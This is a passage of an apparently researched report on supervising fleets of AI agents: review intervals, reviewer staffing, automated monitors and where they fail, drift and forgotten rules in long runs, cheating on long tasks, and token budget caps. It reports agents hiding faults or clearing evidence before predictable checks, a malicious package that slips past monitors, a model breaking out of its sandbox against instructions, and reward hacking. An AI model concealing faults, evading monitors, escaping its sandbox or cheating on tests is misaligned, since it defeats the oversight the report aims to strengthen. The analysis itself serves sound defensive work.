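Damage can also accelerate, as when an agent starts copies that repeat its mistake. Suppose a fault costs $250 at once and the total doubles every hour. With perfect checks and the other numbers unchanged, the best interval is still about 3 hours, but checking once a day would cost over $1.2 million per agent-hour on average, compared with $31 when damage grows steadily. In practice, something like a concurrency cap or an empty account would stop the doubling long before then. A missed check does much more harm when damage accelerates, so an operator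 should choose an interval well below the calculated optimum and also cap the number of agents.

Some faults leave nothing for a reviewer to notice, perhaps because the agent conceals them. The formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch a fault, but a change hidden well enough to pass the first check will probably pass the second for the same reason. If a fifth of faults are invisible to reviewers, extra checks only help with the other four-fifths, and the best interval in the example rises slightly, to about 4.5 hours. It would be better to spend the money on making those faults visible, with logs the agent can't edit or tests it can't see. An agent that can predict the next check may also remove the evidence of a fault beforehand, which is an argument for some unannounced checks.

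The values of λ and h are the weakest part of the calculation. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in either one changes the best interval by a factor of two, which raises the cost by only 25%. A hundredfold error changes it by a factor of ten and multiplies the cost by about five. Errors that large are quite possible, because none of the studies above gives a rate of harmful faults per hour of agent work. Interventions are far too broad a measure, since most have nothing to do with harm.

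An operator can get a rough upper limit on the fault rate from its own records. After n agent-hours without a fault, it can rule out a rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, provided it would have noticed a fault. So 600 fault-free hours are consistent with the example's rate of one fault per 200 hours. After 60,000 fault-free hours, the limit would be one per 20,000 hours, and the best interval would rise to 40 hours. The limit holds only while the model, tools and kind of task stay the same. These records also don't help estimate h, which may be very hard to estimate for a new kind of failure.

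Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes stronger controls where the stakes are high, actions are hard to reverse and the agent has a wide choice of tools or a lasting memory. Sorting agents into a few classes by these criteria and giving each class an interval would be cruder than using the formula, but it would avoid false precision when λ and h are mostly guesses.

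### How many reviewers a fleet needs

If 1,200 agents each need a ten-minute review every 4 hours, there are 300 reviews an hour, enough to keep 50 reviewers busy at all times. Covering those 50 positions around the clock takes about 210 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. This is a minimum, because it leaves no spare capacity. If a few reviews run long, other agents must either pause until a reviewer is free or keep working past the 4-hour mark.

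If an agent makes 100 tool calls an hour and is checked every 4 hours, a ten-minute check gives the reviewer 1.5 seconds per call. The reviewer will therefore read a summary and look at a few details, which lets silent defects through. A proper review could take much longer. *Beyond Code Generation* notes that developers at Google spend about 60 minutes of active work getting an average code change of theirs through review. If a check-in took an hour and cost $120, keeping the 4-hour interval would require 300 reviewers at any moment. The formula would instead extend the interval to almost 10 hours, which would still require about 122.

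In research on human-robot interaction, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced a measure called fan-out in 2003, which is the number of robots one person can handle. It divides the time a robot can work alone plus the time a person must spend on it by the time the person must spend on it. With 4 hours alone and ten minutes of attention, fan-out is 25, so 1,200 agents need 48 people. (The result is slightly below 50 because the 4 hours now begin after the review ends.)

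Fan-out is easy to misuse for this purpose. In Olsen and Goodrich's work, the time a robot is left alone depends on how long it stays effective without help, whereas a supervision interval is how long an operator is willing to leave an agent alone. A neglected robot typically slows down or stops, which the operator can see. A coding agent that has gone wrong may stay as busy as ever, so one person can have a good fan-out, keeping 25 agents productive, while noticing very few of their faults.

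OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or almost 25 agent-hours per person per day. With a ten-minute review every 4 agent-hours, each person would spend about an hour a day on check-ins, on average. The median researcher used a little over $600 of model time a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000, so check-ins would take the heaviest users much longer.

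Review is tiring as well as slow. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so a company that chose between them by accuracy alone could end up needing about a third more reviewers.

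The number of reviewers needed grows in direct proportion to the number of agents. With 30,000 agents running at once, the original schedule would require 1,250 reviewers at any moment, and more than 5,000 employees to cover all shifts. Few companies would accept that, so a large fleet will have either long intervals between reviews or software that does most of the reviewing.

### Automated monitors as the first reviewer

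There is a strong case for having software review an agent's actions first, because a monitor can examine every action before it happens and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study, the automated monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and its performance stayed steady as sessions got longer. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions with this monitor than under the previous default.

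Evidence from real use is more ambiguous. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The sample also omits sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

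If a monitor immediately stops 89% of faults, λ in the formula falls to 11% of its former value for the human reviewer. The best interval between human checks then rises from 4 hours to about 12 if every check succeeds, or from 2.3 hours to about 7 if half do. At any moment, the fleet of 1,200 would need about 17 reviewers if every check succeeds and about 29 if half do.

False alarms use up some of this saving. In Anthropic's two-stage monitor, a quick filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check reduces this to 0.4%. If 1,200 agents each make 100 tool calls an hour, a 0.4% rate produces 480 false alarms an hour. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 16 people, or 340 with the quick filter alone. Anthropic avoids most of this work by telling the agent to find a safer route after a block. A human steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and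 if no user is present, the run ends.

The slower check reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the monitor on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick filter missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. Still, 17% is probably a better guide to everyday mistakes than the 11% missed in the study of testers, where the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic says the monitor is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

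The main objection is that a monitor built from a similar model may share the agent's weaknesses. *Beyond Code Generation* raises the question of what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. Anthropic has tried to create some independence by showing its monitor the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the monitor to approve something.

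Even so, the monitor may share a weakness with the agent it checks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake when it treats a vague request as permission. No study found so far measures how often an agent and its monitor fail on the same cases, so it isn't clear how serious this overlap is.

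Human reviewers may not catch much that the monitor misses. In the study of testers, the monitor blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only six that the monitor allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both. The numbers are small, and a fresh reviewer with time to investigate would probably catch more than a tester in the middle of a task.

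Some attacks would get past either kind of reviewer. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the files are harmful. Willison agrees that constant approval prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hijacked agents. As a defence, he prefers running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if misused.

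People should therefore also look at some runs that the monitor hasn't flagged. A check-in every 7 or 12 hours, or a random sample of unflagged runs, can catch some of the faults the monitor missed, and it is the operator's only regular way to estimate how many there are.

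## Whether longer runs go wrong more often

An agent that works for ten hours has more chances to misbehave than one that works for one hour. It is much less clear whether its tenth hour is riskier than its first. In experiments, agents have lost track of their rules and built on their own errors as a run went on. But no study found so far measures whether the hourly rate of deliberate misconduct, such as cheating or getting around a restriction, rises during a run. Most of the evidence is about failed tasks or broken formatting rules, often in models that are now outdated.

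### What a fresh start would change

The formula for the supervision interval assumed that faults arrive at a constant rate. If they do, splitting a long run into short ones helps only because somebody checks the work in between. If the rate rises during a run, replacing the agent with a fresh one also helps. The new agent gets the task, the rules and a short handover note, but not the old conversation.

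The table gives the chance of at least one act of misconduct in ten hours of work for three invented patterns of risk. It assumes that ten fresh agents can do the same work as one agent in a long run.

| Risk in each hour | One ten-hour run | Ten fresh one-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% throughout | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Rises from 0.1% to 1% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Falls from 1% to 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.6% |

All three long runs are equally dangerous, so counting incidents per run can't distinguish the patterns of risk within a run. If the risk falls over time, perhaps because an agent makes its worst mistakes before it has learned its environment, restarting the agent nearly doubles the danger.

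An ordinary check-in isn't a fresh start, because the resumed agent gets its old conversation back, along with any risk that comes from it.

### OpenAI's long-running model

According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox. The long-running model that the company withdrew and later restored often kept trying. In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the submission, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its method.

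OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A check-in after 30 minutes might have prevented this, but one after two hours would have come too late.

Persistence alone can produce the difference between the old models and the new one, so the hour of searching doesn't show that the model became more dangerous over time. If an agent tries once a minute and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, it will succeed within an hour about 70% of the time, even though the agent itself doesn't change. With the same odds per attempt, an agent that gives up after three attempts will succeed only about 6% of the time.

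The models' trouble remembering instructions in long runs is better evidence that the rate of misconduct rises as a run goes on. According to OpenAI, training a model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. If forgetting causes misconduct, later hours are riskier than earlier ones, and developers can reduce the difference by training. OpenAI published no figures on how much riskier the later hours were or how much of the problem remains.

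### Reading the risk off success rates

METR's time-horizon data offer far more numbers, though they concern failed tasks, not misconduct. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A task consists of many steps, each of which could end the attempt, and the risk per unit of task length is constant. An agent's success rate then has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. (The hours measure how long a person would need.)

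Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 when the risk is constant, below 1 when it falls and above 1 when it rises. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If this reading is correct, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour, which is an argument against restarting it.

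*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because it compares different tasks. Suppose that an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. It completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks, 61.5% of two-hour tasks, 54.8% of three-hour tasks and 51.2% of four-hour tasks. The risk is constant within each task, but if these figures are treated as a single process, it appears to fall from 26% in the first hour to 7% in the fourth. This happens because hard tasks account for a shrinking share of the successes as tasks get longer.

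Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a run. If the risk is constant, the agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. If the risk rises, it is less likely to complete the two-hour task. Zhao applied this idea to two public releases of METR's data, with about 42,000 and 24,000 runs, and none of the main analyses gave a clear sign of falling risk. In the older release, the results pointed to rising risk for the five most capable models. The newer release is less clear, since the same method pointed to rising risk for three of the five leading models it could test, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

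Even the stronger result doesn't establish that agents get worse as they work, because the two-hour tasks are not longer versions of the one-hour tasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests treating a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. On this view, an agent fails an eight-hour task because the task is too hard, and the decisive mistake may come in the first ten minutes. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit either explanation.

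### Errors that build on errors

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the length of artificial tasks across 10,664 runs with nine models. In long runs, agents got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. Some of this drop may come from early errors carrying forward. In a task about account balances, an agent that gets one balance wrong may report wrong balances from then on, even if it does every later sum correctly.

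Another of Mittal's tasks avoids part of this problem. Agents followed a chain in which each link stayed hidden until they had inspected the one before. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains. At a constant risk of failure per step, it would have completed about 76% of 16-step chains, but it completed only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, compared with an expected 45% at constant risk. Both results are far below the constant-risk figures, as would be expected if risk rose during the run. However, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 steps than on eight, and the percentages could come from only 15 trials each. The models are also old and fairly weak by late 2026 standards.

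Mittal's projections for longer tasks deserve less trust. The paper reports an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but its formula gives about 2% at that reliability.

Longer runs likely go wrong more often in part because an agent's mistakes stay in its history. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models do worse when they can see many of their past errors, and keeping only the most recent turns in view let them work accurately for longer. Mittal, however, found that shortening the history made success fall off faster. The results probably differ because the tasks did. In the earlier experiment, each step depended only on the current state, so the agent could safely forget the rest. Mittal believes that the agents in the later experiment lost reasoning they still needed.

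A fresh start should therefore keep the correct results and drop the errors. Telling them apart requires a check-in unless there is a reliable test.

Longer simulations show occasional collapses rather than a smooth decline. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly linked to how full the model's memory was. An average failure rate per hour hides this difference between runs. A check-in can end a run that has collapsed, but it is much less clear that replacing agents on a schedule while they are still working well would prevent collapses.

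### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. Each agent had a goal, such as low carbon emissions, and received emails and news articles that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to its original goal.

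The agents drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of 64 steps, but it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether length itself caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the history with examples of the agent replying in random text, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy behaviour from their own history. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

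*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the portfolio experiment with newer models. Under pressure from emails and news, all except GPT-4o mini kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and let it continue. Several models carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. All the models in this test inherited the same run, so another history might have affected them differently.

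For a recent model, the content of the transcript seems to matter more than its length. If a programmer's agent has gone wrong and she passes its transcript to a better model, that model may continue in the same direction. It is safer to pass on only the task and the files she has checked.

### Rules that drop out of memory

A long run also fills the model's memory, which can make the agent follow a rule less often even if its goal hasn't changed. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models eight formatting rules during a simulated technical investigation. With extra tool descriptions in its memory, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number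 would have thought the model was still following instructions.

The amount of text in the conversation predicted broken rules, but the number of turns didn't. In the two models Gamage tested with neutral filler of similar length, the content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the descriptions' effect. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule at any length. Gamage treats the formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules, but hasn't tested whether a ban on revealing passwords weakens in the same way. Such a ban may well hold up better, because developers train models to protect that kind of information but not to avoid bullet points.

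*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measures how many rules disappear when the harness condenses a conversation. On average, about one of three rules is missing after the first summary, and about two of the three are missing after the tenth. But for the two models with the largest memories, condensing the conversation earlier or later did not meaningfully change task performance. A company that checked only whether its agents finished their work would not notice the missing rules.

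*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests whether agents still follow restrictions after their conversation is summarised. Agents had an opportunity to act outside their authority in four areas of work where violations were common. None did so when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept the restrictions, but they did in 87% of cases when the summary left the restrictions out. The researchers removed the restrictions on purpose and always made the unsafe action available, so the 87% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary long runs. But the result is good evidence that the danger comes from losing the restrictions rather than from summarising itself.

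If this explanation is right, the risk jumps whenever a summary drops a rule. Repeating the rules after each summary should remove most of the danger while letting the run continue. Starting fresh helps only if the handover note includes the rules, and a note can omit them just as a summary can.

### Longer attempts fail less predictably

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of short and long attempts at the same task. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and measured how much of its error was inconsistent. The paper calls a model incoherent when it gives a different wrong answer each time, rather than repeating the same one.

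In one study, models' errors became more incoherent, meaning more varied, as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The errors in the longer attempts were still more incoherent, but those attempts failed about as often as the shorter ones.

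Length could also be a result of failure, since a model that has gone wrong may take longer to finish. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which points toward this explanation. The link between length and incoherence still matters for supervision, because a monitor trained on past failures will be less useful if future ones look different.

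### Cheating on long tasks

Cheating is closer to misconduct than a wrong answer is, but it makes performance on long tasks hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

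| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Each way of handling cheating also distorts any estimate of how risk changes with length. Counting it as failure makes a model that cheats on long tasks look unable to do them. Counting it as success hides the misconduct. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

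This last detail suggests that cheating was especially common on some long tasks. It doesn't show that the cheating came late in the run, because a model can start looking for hidden answers in its first minute. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

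*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of programming tasks that take agents many hours, shows why comparing long runs with short ones can mislead. At least one agent tried to cheat in 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, although no attempt earned credit. Several attempts needed 30 to 40 steps or more, so a very low limit on run length would have prevented them. But the attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. An agent that cheats may therefore finish early, and a researcher who compared finished runs by length could conclude that agents are more likely to cheat in short runs.

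Longer tasks also tend to differ from shorter ones in ways other than length. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that cheating generally became more common as tasks grew from two steps to seven, but the rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The paper attributes the sharp rise to the fifth step being the first at which agents had to produce a result they couldn't check themselves. A chart of cheating against length would therefore show an upward trend even if length itself had no effect.

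*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao) compared the pass rates of agents' programs on tests the agents could see and tests they couldn't. Among the larger gaps, at the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The researchers interpret the gap as a measure of cheating. Some of it certainly was, including a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs. But weaker models had larger gaps, a pattern that honest but incomplete work would also produce. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

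The same study followed the gap as agents kept working on one program, so differences between tasks don't affect the comparison. More work didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. This is some of the best evidence that extra time on a fixed task can make an agent's work less honest, or at least less faithful to the request. But the agents kept trying to improve their scores on the visible tests, so the result may not apply to long runs with a different kind of feedback.

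### Steadier models with more persistence

Newer models could make long runs safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Menon and colleagues found almost no drift in newer models where GPT-4o mini had drifted, so evidence from 2025 probably overstates how quickly a current agent loses its goal. But OpenAI's model kept looking for a way out of its sandbox when its predecessors would have stopped, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate. Drift is a different kind of failure from these, so reducing it won't necessarily reduce the others.

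Steadiness is also useful only if the agent is pursuing the right goal. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because agents can't stick to a goal for long. An agent that forgets its instructions may also forget a harmful plan. As models improve, checks will find less drift, but the case for stopping a persistent agent before it has made hundreds of attempts will get stronger.

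### What a clean experiment would vary

To separate the effect of a run's length from the difficulty of long tasks, experimenters would have to assign the length themselves instead of comparing runs that happened to be long or short. Zhao proposes running nested parts of the same task many times each, such as the first hour, the first two hours and all eight hours.

To study misconduct, experimenters could put the same opportunity in every run, such as a readable file of test answers, and choose at random whether it appears in the first hour or the eighth. In the eighth-hour group, some agents would keep their full history, some would keep it but receive the rules again just before the opportunity, and some would be replaced by a fresh agent with a handover note. If agents with a full history cheat more often in the eighth hour than in the first, and repeating the rules removes the difference,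 the cause is that agents forget the rules. If only the fresh start removes it, something else in the history is responsible. The experimenters should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and test older and newer models separately.

The rarer the misconduct, the more runs a study needs to detect an increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, each group needs about 200 runs. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per group, or more than 18,000 agent-hours for a group whose runs last eight hours. Starting the agents from recorded histories, as Menon and colleagues did, would take much less agent time, but an agent may respond differently to a history that another agent produced.

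## Whether smaller budgets make agents less dangerous

A smaller budget makes an agent less dangerous if the harm takes a lot of work, like breaking into a company's network machine by machine, but not if it takes little, like deleting the company's database. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It found that agents solve fewer hard tasks when they have fewer tokens. Its studies measure what agents can do when asked, not how much harm they cause.

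### Why hard tasks need more tokens

An agent uses tokens on every step, including the ones that fail. To find a flaw in a server, it may have to test nineteen ideas that fail, and read the results of each, before one works. Harder tasks usually take more steps and more failed attempts, so a budget that is ample for an easy task can run out halfway through a hard one.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve it. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking exercises, the tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, with a lot of variation. As a rule of thumb, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than proportionally, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. *Think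 Fast* (2026), which estimates how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning, finds a steeper rise than AISI's paper does, with problems that take people ten times as long needing about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

For each task, AISI used the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so agents wasting tokens can't explain the whole pattern. But a better model may need far fewer tokens than those runs did.

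### What larger budgets add

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than evaluators had typically used. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the harness summarised the conversation when it got too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to AISI's limit.

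| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

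The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Budgets still matter in software, despite the small gains there. According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the improvement came below the budgets that evaluators already allow, so a cap has to be well below those budgets to limit what a coding agent can do.

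Extra tokens seem to help most on tasks such as hacking, where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The study reused AISI's results from 71 hacking exercises, on which all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Around 8% of the exercises required at least 10 million tokens to solve.

The longest test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The agent has to complete 32 steps, including stealing login credentials, moving between machines and finally extracting data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model it tested finished the attack on a budget under 30 million tokens.

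A budget cap has to be much smaller to make a real difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so halving the 50-million cap would lower the success rate only to about 25%.

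AISI estimated time horizons under a much larger cut. At 80% reliability, the best current models could handle hacking tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens, but only about two hours with 2.5 million. So an agent with a twentieth of the tokens could do tasks about a seventh as long. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

These budgets are small in dollars. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a company's cap of $60 per run, which might seem strict, wouldn't have stopped any of them.

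### Open mathematics problems on $300 each

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested five models on open mathematical problems under a spending cap (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model made one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A solution had to be a proof or disproof that software could verify.

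Four of the models solved no conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Its other 66 attempts reached the spending limit before the 72-hour limit.

Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and the model solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $363 and $1,384, so a strict $300 cap would have blocked all three solutions. But the larger budgets produced relatively few solutions for the money. Epoch's spending rose from roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000 across all attempts, while the number of solutions rose from two to five. Astra also made 172 attempts at other conjectures, all of which failed.

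Epoch also varied the set-up and the number of attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget. The $300 result is also partly a reconstruction. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the harness calculated Astra's spending at another model's lower prices, so attempts that reached the limit had actually spent $545 to $572. They corrected for this afterwards by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices. One of the three later solutions had first appeared in the benchmark run, but it cost $405 and so didn't count towards the $300 result.

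### Costly harms and cheap ones

AISI and Epoch set out to measure models' ability, and AISI's main conclusion is that small budgets make models look weaker than they are. The same effect is useful for a safety limit. If an agent needs at least 30 million tokens to finish a 20-hour network attack, a cap of 10 million should stop it from finishing one in a single run.

A cap does almost nothing to prevent harms that take little work. A person can delete a live database in under a minute. By AISI's rule of thumb, an agent would need a few thousand tokens to do the same, probably fewer than it needs just to read the files for the login bug.

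Some harmful tasks that need a large budget also do damage before they are finished. If a cap ends the simulated attack two-thirds of the way through, the database may be safe, but the attacker may already hold stolen credentials and control several machines. A real company would have to treat this as a break-in, even though AISI would record the attack as unfinished.

The agents in these studies were also trying to do what the researchers asked, so the results can show only that an agent on a small budget is less likely to succeed at something harmful if the attempt takes a lot of work. They can't show whether the agent is less likely to make the attempt.

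Capping each run at the budget used in a safety test also makes the test more informative, at least about harms that one run could cause. This benefit follows more directly from AISI's findings. Suppose a developer tests a model with 2 million tokens per task and finds that it nearly always fails at dangerous tasks. If customers can then run it with 50 million tokens, the test is weak evidence of what they can do with it. Capping each run at 2 million tokens would make real use match the test much more closely.

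### The same cap weakens over time

Newer models get more done with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that these models used fewer output tokens to solve tasks on four of the six benchmarks analyzed, including the hacking exercises. The models also solved harder tasks and failed less often, which contributed more to the gain than efficiency did.

AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months when each task had a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, new agents could do tasks about six times as long after a year under the same cap. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded this trend. According to AISI, they succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, even with 2.5 million tokens. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's estimate of a two-hour horizon at the same budget, so it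 is unclear how much the cap still limits what agents can do.

Limits on time or number of actions also restrict newer models less. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If these figures are right, a one-hour limit that would have stopped the older model on a typical task wouldn't stop Astra. A cap on the number of actions may not work much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people.

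Epoch's results illustrate how quickly a spending cap might fail. Astra's proof of one conjecture cost $617. Suppose a harmful task needs the same amount of work, and a company caps each run at $300. This year, the agent would run out of money before it was halfway through. If the price per token then halved and a new model needed a third fewer tokens, the task would cost about $206, and the agent could finish it within the cap.

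| | This year | After costs fall threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the task | $617 | $206 |
| Cap of $300 | Blocks the task | Allows it, with $94 to spare |
| Token cap equal to $300 at this year's price | Covers 49% of the task | Covers 73% of the task |

Falling prices don't affect the token cap, so it still blocks the task, but if the next model again needs a third fewer tokens, the whole task will fit within the cap. If a task costs C and the cap is B, the cap blocks the task until the cost has halved log₂(C/B) times. That is just over one halving for a $617 task with a $300 cap, and about 3.3 halvings for a cap at a tenth of the task's cost.

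When costs fall threefold, the company could lower its cap from $300 to $100. Its agents could still do everything they can do today, as long as the cost of their ordinary work falls by the same factor. But the company will probably be tempted to keep the $300 cap and give its agents harder work.

A fixed cap also holds back the newest models most, since they gain more than older ones from extra tokens. In AISI's data for models released over the past year, the time horizon of frontier models grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. So even if a cap limits agents less each year, the gap between what they can do under it and what they could do with more tokens can still grow.

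### Splitting the work over many runs

Someone who reaches the cap on one run can start another, so the cap's effect depends on how much less an agent can do in several short runs than in one long one.

On some tasks, splitting a compute budget into several shorter attempts loses nothing. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the average success rate on all five benchmarks, by 19 points on the expert questions but only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On the software and mathematics tasks, splitting began to help only when the total was several million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. The newest models benefited least, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts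 than with one long one.

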